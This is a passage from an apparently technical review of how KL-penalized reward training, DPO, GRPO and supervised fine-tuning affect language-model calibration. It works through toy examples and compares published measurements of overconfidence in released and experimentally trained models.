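| Outcome-based | 1 | 77.7% | 77.1% |
| Outcome-based | 0.1 | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Outcome-based | 0.01 | above 99.99% | 99.3% |
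| Preference-based | 1 | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| Preference-based | 0.1 | 99.99% | 96.7% |
| Preference-based | 0.01 | above 99.99% | 99.6% |

Forward KL concentrates probability less than reverse KL at the same β. When β is small, B keeps a probability of about 0.75 × β in the outcome-based case, whereas under reverse KL its probability shrinks exponentially. But the model is overconfident in every row, and part of the difference comes only from the scale of β. A reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.216 would also give 93.7%. With two possible answers, either penalty can produce any confidence the other can if β is adjusted.

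In the published version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that a weak penalty tends to concentrate the target whether the KL is forward or reverse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than was useful. This fits the idea that forward KL concentrates the model less, but the comparison did not measure calibration. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO may have been estimating a forward KL by accident, so it can be unclear which direction was used in training.

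Adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward is also different from minimizing forward KL to a target. The latter amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target and is mode-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the penalized version is not, in general, equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed distribution. Neither method would calibrate the model in this example. A perfect forward-KL fit to the reverse-KL target would reproduce the target's 99.2%.

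### When several responses earn the same reward

In the 70/30 example, A earns more than B on average. But a verifier also creates exact ties, because every correct response to a question earns 1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, for any β and either direction of KL, so a correct response that was 100 times less likely than another correct one stays 100 times less likely. They count this as a cause of collapse, because training never raises the probability of the rare correct response relative to the common one. Still, the target is no more concentrated among the correct responses than the reference model was.

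Dymetman shows what happens to ties with and without the penalty. His example has five possible responses, and the first three are correct.

| Distribution | 1 (right) | 2 (right) | 3 (right) | 4 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always the first response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference restricted to right responses | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

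Without a penalty, the last two rows are equally good, as is any other mixture of the three correct responses. The reverse-KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of the restricted reference, which is at a distance of 0.69 from the reference model, compared with 2.30 for a model that always gives the first response. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the restricted reference, which is the closest fully correct distribution to the reference model. The most likely response under the restricted reference has a probability of only 44%. In this ideal case, the penalty preserves variety that the model could lose if it were trained on expected reward alone.

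*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why by splitting the KL into three parts. One part measures the change in the total probability of a correct response, and the other two measure shifts in probability among correct responses and among incorrect ones. The first part limits accuracy, so under either direction of KL the optimum falls short of full correctness whenever the reference model is imperfect. The part for correct responses resists collapse.

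Proposition 4.1 of Ma and colleagues, that every optimum puts all its probability on one response, also fails when responses tie for the highest reward. Their proof treats the problem as a linear program over all probability distributions. Such a program always has an optimum at a corner of the permitted region, and each corner here is a model that always gives the same response. But if two corners are both optimal, every point between them is optimal too. In their appendix, they find that any distribution over correct responses reaches the maximum, but they then restrict their conclusion to optima at a corner.

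Collapse among correct responses does not make the model overconfident. If the three correct responses are different wordings of one answer, sample agreement and accuracy are both 100% in each of the last two rows of the table. If they are three different correct answers, the restricted reference is underconfident, with 44% agreement and 100% accuracy, and collapsing to one answer would improve its calibration.

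Ties harm calibration when the model does not know which answer is right. Suppose a group of questions look the same to the model, A is right on 40% of them, B on 40% and C on 20%, and the reference model gives the answers in those proportions. As β shrinks, the target gives A and B 50% each. The model's confidence is then 50% and its accuracy 40%, a gap of 10 points. If training instead collapsed onto A, the gap would be 60 points. The penalized objective explains 10 of those points, and the other 50 would have to come from the limits of the model or the path training takes.

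### When the model cannot reach its target

Dymetman's explanation of collapse starts from the limits on what a model can represent. Even a simple check on the finished text can define a target distribution that no model generating text token by token can represent exactly, so training must produce a different distribution.

He compares two candidates in the five-response example. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in almost the same proportions as the restricted reference. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the third response 88% of the probability. The second earns 0.05 more reward and is 0.78 further from the reference in reverse KL, so it scores higher overall when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. With a forward-KL penalty, it is 1.04 further away and scores higher when β is below about 0.048. A weak enough penalty therefore favors the second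 candidate in either direction, and the direction changes the threshold only a little.

Dymetman also trained a very small model that cannot match its target distribution. It writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes the check if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the third token cannot depend directly on the first. The reference model passes 35% of the time. After training at β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although nine sequences pass the check.

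The textbook account of mode-seeking describes this restricted model well. Dymetman recommends minimizing the forward KL from the restricted reference instead, which rewards the model for covering all the correct responses. The restricted model that best meets this objective keeps far more variety, but it passes the check only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference. The restricted model cannot have both high accuracy and wide coverage, and minimizing the reverse KL favors accuracy while minimizing the forward KL favors coverage.

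Dymetman repeated the exercise with a model that can represent the target exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small, so model limits are not the whole explanation either. The early updates pushed the model towards a single correct sequence before it got near the target. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the training path as well as the objective.

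### Do likelier answers pull ahead during training?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a general explanation for such paths. Its model has a separate adjustable score, z, for each possible outcome, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward with no penalty, in steps so small that time is continuous. The log-ratio of two outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

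p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gets the larger update. The paper describes a feedback loop in which probability ratios grow exponentially, even between outcomes with equal rewards.

The equation is correct, but it does not imply exponential growth. In the outcome-based 70/30 example, the model keeps becoming more overconfident, but more and more slowly. The log-odds of A rise at a rate of 0.8 × q × (1 − q), where q is the probability of A, and this rate falls towards zero as q approaches 1. If going from 70% to 90% takes one unit of training time, going from 70% to 99% takes about 11 units, and going from 70% to 99.9% takes about 104.

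For two correct responses that tie, both advantages equal 1 − accuracy, and the rate becomes

(p_i − p_j) × (1 − accuracy)

The next table shows the solution to this equation for a model that starts with two correct responses at 42% and 28% and one wrong response at 30%. One unit of time is the time the model takes to reach 90% accuracy.

| Accuracy | Training time | Likelier response's share of the correct probability |
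|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 99% | 10 | 78% |
| 99.9% | 91 | 90% |

The likelier response pulls ahead far more slowly than exponentially, though its share would still approach 100% with unlimited training. For tied responses, the difference between exp(−z_i) and exp(−z_j) stays constant throughout training, so the lower score levels off as the higher one grows without limit. The paper is therefore right that this idealized process eventually collapses, but it overstates the speed.

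The result also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient, a variant that corrects for how scores translate into probabilities, changes the log-ratio at a rate of r_i − r_j. The probability ratio then does grow exponentially when rewards differ, but responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

Neither rule predicts collapse in the simplest case of real uncertainty. If A and B are each right on half of a group of indistinguishable questions, both have an average reward of 0.5, so their advantages and the expected update are zero. Random variation between samples can still push the model away from 50/50, and only a penalty pulls it back. The strength of this pull is proportional to β, so a very small β may have little effect before training ends.

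An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that real training can concentrate a model on one of two tied answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and gave both numbers the same reward when the format was right. The target therefore keeps the reference model's ratio between the two numbers at every β. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary reward collapsed onto a single number. Most collapsed onto 1, which the reference model already favored. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain much of the collapse, but any run that settled on 2 moved away from its target.

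### Training without a penalty

Two outcome-based recipes from 2025 that Dymetman cites, DAPO and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, have no KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL only when the penalty is used, so the equivalence does not cover all outcome-based training.

Overconfidence appears without the penalty too. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a penalty weight of zero. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Their measure of calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

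The reverse-KL penalty therefore cannot be the shared cause of overconfidence in preference-based and outcome-based training. However, both can maximize expected reward with little restraint. Without a penalty, the size and number of updates limit how far the model moves from the reference model. *Lecture 10* adds that training still tends towards solutions close to the reference model because the model learns from its own samples.

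### Predictions that separate one cause from two

If reward maximization is the shared cause, both kinds of training should harm calibration equally when they move the model equally far from the reference. In the 70/30 example, a reverse KL of 0.12 corresponds to 90% confidence in A and a reverse KL of 0.31 to 99%, whichever reward produced it. If one kind of training did much more harm at the same distance, the extra harm would probably come from a fault in its reward. The distance has to be measured over final answers only, because the KL between whole responses also includes changes in length, tone and wording. Complete collapse onto A adds only 0.36, so these changes could easily hide it. The fairest comparison uses questions on which accuracy has not changed, since some of the distance on other questions comes from learning the right answer.

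Temperature scaling offers another test. If raters are accurate, a single temperature should work better for the preference-trained model than for the outcome-trained one. A fall in AUROC, which no temperature can repair, would suggest a very weak penalty or an effect of the path of training, and it could occur with either kind of reward.

The two accounts also differ on which kinds of confidence training should inflate. Reward maximization should inflate answer probability and sample agreement under both kinds of training, but it gives no direct reason for stated confidence to rise. If preference-based training mainly inflated stated confidence and outcome-based training mainly inflated sample agreement, that would be good evidence for two causes.

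If the two kinds of training share a cause of overconfidence, some remedies should work for both. An entropy term with a suitable weight should reduce overconfidence under both rewards, whereas removing raters' bias towards confident wording should help only in preference-based training. Raising β is a less informative test because it keeps the model closer to the reference and so reduces the effect of any faulty reward. Changing the KL from reverse to forward should help somewhat at the same β, but most of the benefit should disappear if β is then adjusted so that the model's distribution over final answers moves as far from the reference as it did under the reverse KL.

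## Measurements of released models before and after reward training

The simplest test of these predictions is to measure a model before and after reward training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this comparison using answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before RLHF but matched it much less well afterward. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had already described this loss of calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and found that adjusting a single temperature corrected most of it. Xiao and colleagues' 2025 paper nevertheless credits OpenAI with the first observation.

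That repair fits the theory of preference-based training, in which maximizing reward multiplies all log-odds by the same factor. But it is weak evidence, because any process that scales all log-odds by roughly the same factor would allow the same repair. The repair does suggest that RLHF had not erased the difference between likely and unlikely answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) report a similar finding for multiple-choice questions in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*.

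*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence RLHF models state is often better calibrated than their token probabilities. We would expect this if reward maximization inflates the probability of answers but has little effect on stated confidence. But the paper compared the two measures only in models that had already been through RLHF, so it doesn't show whether RLHF also made stated confidence worse.

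Few developers have followed OpenAI's example, and outsiders cannot test the pretrained versions of closed models. The later evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Sample agreement in base and instruct models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest set of measurements, more than 650 evaluations of sample agreement. They tested base models, which have only had pretraining, and instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions).

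For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt and sampled 50 responses. Confidence was the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and accuracy was whether that answer was right. They asked for answers as a word or phrase, as a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids sharp boundaries between confidence bins.

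| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest ones, so good calibration does not require high accuracy. The wording of the answer also made little difference to calibration.

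The instruct category is too broad to identify a cause, because developers may combine supervised fine-tuning, preference-based training and outcome-based training in one instruct model. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The base and supervised models, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated.

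This result is the clearest evidence from released models that preference-based training harms calibration. It also favors the explanation that DPO concentrates the model's answers. Raters may reward a confident tone, but sample agreement depends only on which answer each response gives, so a preference for confident wording would not directly make 50 responses name the same city. However, the result comes from a single line of models.

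### Reasoning makes base models underconfident

Base models that reason step by step are underconfident, which complicates any study of outcome-based training because developers mostly apply it to models that reason at length. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this underconfidence to how they measure accuracy. On GSM8K, the most common answer is almost always right, but it is often only slightly more common than the next.

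Suppose that 30 of 50 responses give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, so the confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every question of this kind, accuracy is close to 100%, and the model is underconfident by about 40 points. If outcome-based training then raises the number of right responses to 48, confidence rises to 96% and the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Reward maximization has concentrated the model's answers, as the theory predicts, and this has improved its calibration.

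A model that gives short answers usually starts out calibrated, so the same concentration of probability makes it overconfident immediately. Comparing a preference-trained model on trivia with an outcome-trained model on mathematics could therefore make the two kinds of training appear to have different effects when they had the same one.

The accuracy measure matters as much as the confidence measure. If we instead score a single response drawn at random, the model in the example is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence before training, and 96% of the time at 96% confidence after. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so by this measure training did not change its calibration.

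A model can show little overconfidence on a benchmark it has nearly solved. If it gives the same answer every time, its confidence is 100% and its calibration error equals its error rate. A model with 97% accuracy therefore cannot be more than 3 percentage points overconfident on average. This may help explain why instruct models that reason are underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

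Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation for why reasoning harms calibration. They took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained a small add-on for each to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated when the add-on predicted this distribution accurately. When the models reasoned step by step, the add-on predicted it poorly and calibration error was high.

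### Answer probability and temperature scaling

Xiao and colleagues (2025) measure models' confidence on multiple-choice questions with four options. They rescale the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to 1 and take the highest as the model's confidence. For one model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, they plot calibration error after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They conclude that pretrained models are typically well calibrated and that preference training makes them overconfident.

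They also tested three other models that they describe as preference-trained, and tried to correct all four with temperature scaling. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later remeasured the same four models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. The next table gives the ECE of answer probability from both papers. "Same benchmarks" means the temperature was fitted on other questions from the test benchmarks, and "other data" means it was fitted on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

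| Model | Xiao and colleagues: original | Same benchmarks | Jin and colleagues: original | Same benchmarks | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted to the same benchmarks removes between 42% and 60% of the error in the first paper and leaves an error of at most 0.06 in the second. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding. But a temperature fitted to Alpaca made calibration worse for two of the four models. Temperatures transfer better between similar tests. When Xiao and colleagues applied theirs to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ECE fell for all four models, though by only 12% for OLMo-2.

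In the idealized theory, one temperature corrects a preference-trained model on every question, but the assumptions behind that result are unlikely to hold equally for trivia, medicine and casual requests. A temperature's failure to transfer between these kinds of question therefore shows that the exact correction is of little practical use, but it does not refute the theory.

We cannot tell from the table whether a single temperature corrects models better after preference-based training than after outcome-based training, partly because the labels are unreliable. Xiao and colleagues call Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B a DPO model, but the version they link to is not marked as the DPO checkpoint and may be the final one, which also had outcome-based training. If so, the theory predicts that a single temperature should correct it less well than the others. It has the largest remaining error in the first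 paper but the smallest in the second.

Xiao and colleagues label Vicuna an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. If that description is complete, Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 was measured after supervised fine-tuning, not preference-based training, and only OLMo-2 and Mistral are clear cases of DPO.

A model's measured calibration error also depends on the benchmarks and on how answers are grouped by confidence. Mistral's ECE is 0.201 in one paper and 0.335 in the other, while Vicuna's is 0.142 in one and 0.058 in the other. The papers' benchmarks overlap, but the second paper also includes ARC-Challenge. When Xiao and colleagues used 14 confidence groups instead of 10, OLMo-2's ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.133 to 0.091. Small differences between models or stages therefore mean little. Xiao and colleagues also chose these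 four models because they were badly calibrated, after finding that the official Llama-3.1-8B was not, so the figures overstate how common the problem is.

Jin and colleagues also measured sample agreement, using open-ended questions from TriviaQA. The calibration error was 0.051 for Llama-3.1-Tulu, 0.142 for Vicuna, 0.072 for OLMo-2 and 0.074 for Mistral. Mistral, which had by far the highest error on answer probability, is close to OLMo-2 here, and Vicuna, which had the lowest, now has the highest. Both the questions and the kind of confidence differ between the two measurements, so the results don't show which caused the change in ranking. Either way, a model's calibration error on multiple-choice letters is a poor guide to its error on free answers.

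### Overconfidence after supervised tuning alone

Reward maximization does not appear to be the only cause of overconfidence, because supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss as pretraining, also harms calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) measured answer probability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They found that instruction-tuned models were visibly more overconfident than the pretrained models they came from.

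Released instruct models may have had reward training too, but Huang and colleagues also did their own fine-tuning of pretrained models, with no reward at any point. They trained each model with and without label smoothing, a change to the log loss that discourages extreme confidence. Ordinary log loss is lowest when the model gives the next token in the example a probability of 100%. With their version of smoothing, the loss is lowest when that probability is about 90% and the other 10% is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary.

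| Fine-tuning data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Each cell gives the ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it. Accuracy hardly changed. Without smoothing, the errors range from 0.038 to 0.353, nearly the same range as for the supposedly preference-trained models above. An ECE of 0.15 in a finished model is therefore no evidence of reward training.

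Nakkiran and colleagues found that a supervised model was better calibrated than a DPO model, while Huang and colleagues found that supervised models were worse calibrated than pretrained ones. Both findings are right if calibration deteriorates a little in supervised fine-tuning and more in DPO. A rough comparison across papers gives this some support. Llama-3-8B has an ECE of 0.050 after supervised fine-tuning on the Tulu 3 mixture, while the finished Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B has an ECE of 0.18 to 0.20. However, the pretrained models are different versions of Llama, and the tests contain different questions.

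The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. Llama-3-8B's calibration error is three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only one supervised model, so they may have tested a well-calibrated one. Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, has an error of about 0.34 with all three datasets, which suggests that something in the model itself is responsible.

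The theory of log loss also does not guarantee that supervised models will be calibrated on MMLU. Theorem 7 concerns the loss on the test questions, which can rise while supervised fine-tuning is still reducing the loss on the training examples.

Supervised fine-tuning with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, can restore calibration in preference-trained models, but it does not prevent miscalibration when training goes too far. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with log loss on the answers. ECE fell to between 0.024 and 0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. When they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 91%, but ECE was between 0.088 and 0.122. Jin and colleagues later applied the answer-only method in their own setup. Accuracy rose on all four models, but ECE was about 0.24 on each.

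Supervised fine-tuning is a third cause of overconfidence, and in most recipes it comes before either kind of reward training. Any study that compares a pretrained model only with a finished one is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of reward training.

### Reasoning models

Research on released reasoning models has mostly studied stated confidence, and the results appear to conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) finds that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without long reasoning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) finds that reasoning models are overconfident. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) cites that paper among several in which stated confidence stays high on wrong answers and can increase as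 the reasoning gets longer.

A model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still badly overconfident, as one example from Tu and colleagues' own measurements shows. They asked models factual questions, recorded how many the models did not attempt, and computed accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence on the questions that all the models in a group had attempted. "Distilled" models have had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

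| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B reasoning model with RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B reasoning model with RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
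| DeepSeek-V3, instruct | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

DeepSeek-R1's calibration error is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, as Yoon and colleagues would expect, but still very large, which is consistent with what Mei and colleagues would expect. If both models are overconfident at every level of confidence, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 77% for V3 and 66% for R1. Higher accuracy then accounts for 7 of the 18 points of improvement, and lower confidence for the other 11. R1 is thus more accurate than V3 but states less confidence, whereas a general drift towards certainty would have raised its confidence.

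At the smaller sizes, by contrast, both reasoning models have higher ECE than the instruct model of the same size, and their accuracy is about the same or lower. The distilled models have the highest ECE of all, even though they had no outcome-based training. The harm may come from long reasoning, or the distilled models may have learned a confident style from the model that wrote their training examples. Neither explanation requires reinforcement learning on a 0/1 reward.

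The number of unanswered questions shows the most consistent change, falling by more than 80% in every group. Outcome-based training can be expected to discourage "I don't know" because a verifier never rewards it. The distilled models may have learned to abstain less by imitating their teachers. The fall in abstentions comes from a flaw in the reward, which is separate from any tendency to concentrate probability.

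ECE on shared questions largely does not reflect this fault, because it excludes the questions the instruct model declined. Tu and colleagues report that accuracy on the newly attempted questions is modest. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with 75% confidence and gets 30% right, which gives an ECE of 0.45. It then starts answering 400 questions it used to decline, with the same confidence, and gets 10% right. Its ECE on the original 500 is unchanged, but its ECE over all 900 is 0.54. DeepSeek-R1's advantage over V3 might therefore shrink if the comparison included every question R1 attempted.

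These figures provide little evidence for or against the shared-cause account, which predicts that outcome-based training has no direct effect on stated confidence. Improvement in one large model and deterioration in several small ones are as compatible with no direct effect as with several effects that partly cancel out.

### Changes inside the model

A study of internal representations suggests a sharper difference between the two kinds of training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed a Tulu 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and outcome-based training. At each checkpoint, they fed the model many texts and recorded the vector of numbers from which it predicts the next token. They then measured how many directions the vectors spread over, a quantity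 called the effective rank:

effective rank = exp( −sum of p × ln p )

Here p is each direction's share of the total variation. With two directions, the effective rank is 2 if each has half the variation, and about 1.4 if one has 90% and the other 10%.

The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during outcome-based training. Li and colleagues connect the fall to a loss of variety in the model's answers. On competition mathematics, the outcome-trained model solved more problems than the DPO model it came from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Outcome-based training had made some solutions more frequent and others too rare to find, which is the sharpening that a small penalty weight should produce.

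Effective rank describes how differently a model represents different texts, not how it divides probability among the answers to one question. Differences in effective rank therefore don't show that outcome-based training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers and preference-based training does not. A model could represent every question distinctly and still be 99% sure of each answer. Something like this seems to happen with DPO, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that it harms calibration and Li and colleagues found that it raises effective rank, though in different models.

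In the Tulu model, supervised fine-tuning made the representations more spread out by this measure, which also undermines one explanation of overconfidence after this training. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning harms calibration by making a model's internal features less diverse. The two papers measure diversity differently, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

The contrast between DPO and outcome-based training may have little to do with preferences. Li and colleagues point out that the DPO loss has the same form as the loss in contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell good examples from bad ones and is known to spread representations out. RLHF with a reward model has no such loss and, like outcome-based training, learns from responses the model generates during training. RLHF might compress representations too, but Li and colleagues did not test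 it. They describe their findings as mainly correlational and did not measure calibration.

### What differs between stages besides the reward

The Tulu recipe illustrates why comparing released models cannot separate the possible causes of calibration loss. Its three stages use different data: example responses, pairs of responses with a preference, and tasks with a checkable answer. A test on trivia or medicine may be closer to one stage's data than to another's. A change in calibration could then reflect how well each stage's training carries over to the test, rather than how its training method affects confidence.

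The order of the stages also affects how much overconfidence each one appears to cause. In this recipe, outcome-based training starts from a model that has already been through DPO. If DPO has raised average confidence on a set of questions from 70% to 97%, later training can add at most 3 points, however strongly it concentrates the model's probabilities. If outcome-based training had come first, it might have caused most of the increase and left little for DPO to add.

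Training stages also differ in length and update size. To test the shared-cause account fairly, we need to know how far each stage moved the distribution over final answers, and none of the measurements above include that distance. A brief DPO run with a large β and a long outcome-based run with no penalty could differ greatly in calibration just because the second moved that distribution further.

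Finally, outcome-based training tends to make responses longer, and reasoning alone changes how well calibrated sample agreement is. Controlling for all these differences requires starting both methods from the same checkpoint and training on the same questions with the same answer format.

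## Experiments that train one model by different methods

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao come close to this design. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one with GRPO and one with DPO. They conclude that log loss produces calibrated confidence and that both reward methods cause overconfidence. Their results fit the first claim, but the second is harder to defend because calibration error fell under both reward methods.

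### One starting model, three training methods

The training data were 35,000 examples from seven tasks. Four tasks require a label: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA (multiple choice), AG News (sorting news articles by topic) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). The other three require a free-form answer: GSM8K, TriviaQA, and a version of TriviaQA that includes retrieved documents.

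On the label tasks, confidence is answer probability, rescaled over the permitted labels. On the free-answer tasks, Xie and colleagues ask the model a second question, "Is this answer correct?", and take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. This is also an answer probability, but for the second question. Training for all three copies included this second question, asked about a mixture of right and wrong answers.

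| Method | Training signal | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Log loss on the correct label, or on one of the model's own responses that reached the right answer | none |
| GRPO | 1 for a correct label, answer or self-assessment, 0 otherwise | 0.001 |
| DPO | The SFT target preferred to a random wrong label or, for free answers, to an empty response | 0.05 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the results were:

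| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The DPO pairs contained no human preferences. The preferred response was always the correct one, so DPO and GRPO used much the same information in different forms. If DPO makes this model more confident, raters' taste for a confident tone therefore cannot be the reason. But the experiment provides little evidence about training on real preferences. Pairs with an empty response provide even less, since they teach the model only that any answer is better than none.

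DPO's lower AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six tasks hardly changed. The DPO model gets about 94% of GSM8K right, so that score depends on relatively few wrong answers. On most tasks, then, models trained with either reward method still tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Rescaling the confidence scores might recover calibrated probabilities from both models, but Xie and colleagues did not try it.

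### How rising accuracy hides rising confidence

Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. Their results for each confidence group can be used to check this explanation. On the four label tasks, the starting model and both reward-trained models are overconfident in nearly every group, so ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
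|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.5% | 82.0% | 0.165 |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 85.5% | 0.139 |
| DPO | 99.4% | 87.5% | 0.120 |
| SFT | 88.2% | 88.7% | 0.022 |

Their explanation is right on these tasks. Both reward methods raised confidence by about 0.9 points, but accuracy rose more, by about 3.5 points under GRPO and 5.5 under DPO, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. If accuracy had stayed at 82.0%, ECE would have risen to about 0.174 under either method.

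Users still benefit from the improvement because they see fewer confident mistakes, but we can't tell from it how the reward affected confidence.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues independently found the same pattern in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with SFT or with GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested each on four datasets. GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve comparisons, from 0.182 to 0.133 on average, while accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.0%. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence rose from about 98.3% to 99.3%. SFT lowered ECE to 0.063.

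That comparison is confounded because the GRPO models, unlike the SFT models, reason before they answer. Once the reasoning ends in "so the answer is B", the model assigns almost all the probability to the letter B, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models and concluded that none of the reasoning led to a calibrated final token, so GRPO had nothing calibrated to reinforce. Agreement among the sampled answers would have been a better measure of the model's doubt than the final token's probability.

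In *SAVOR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, plain GRPO raised accuracy but also increased expected calibration error (ECE).

### A starting model that was already overconfident

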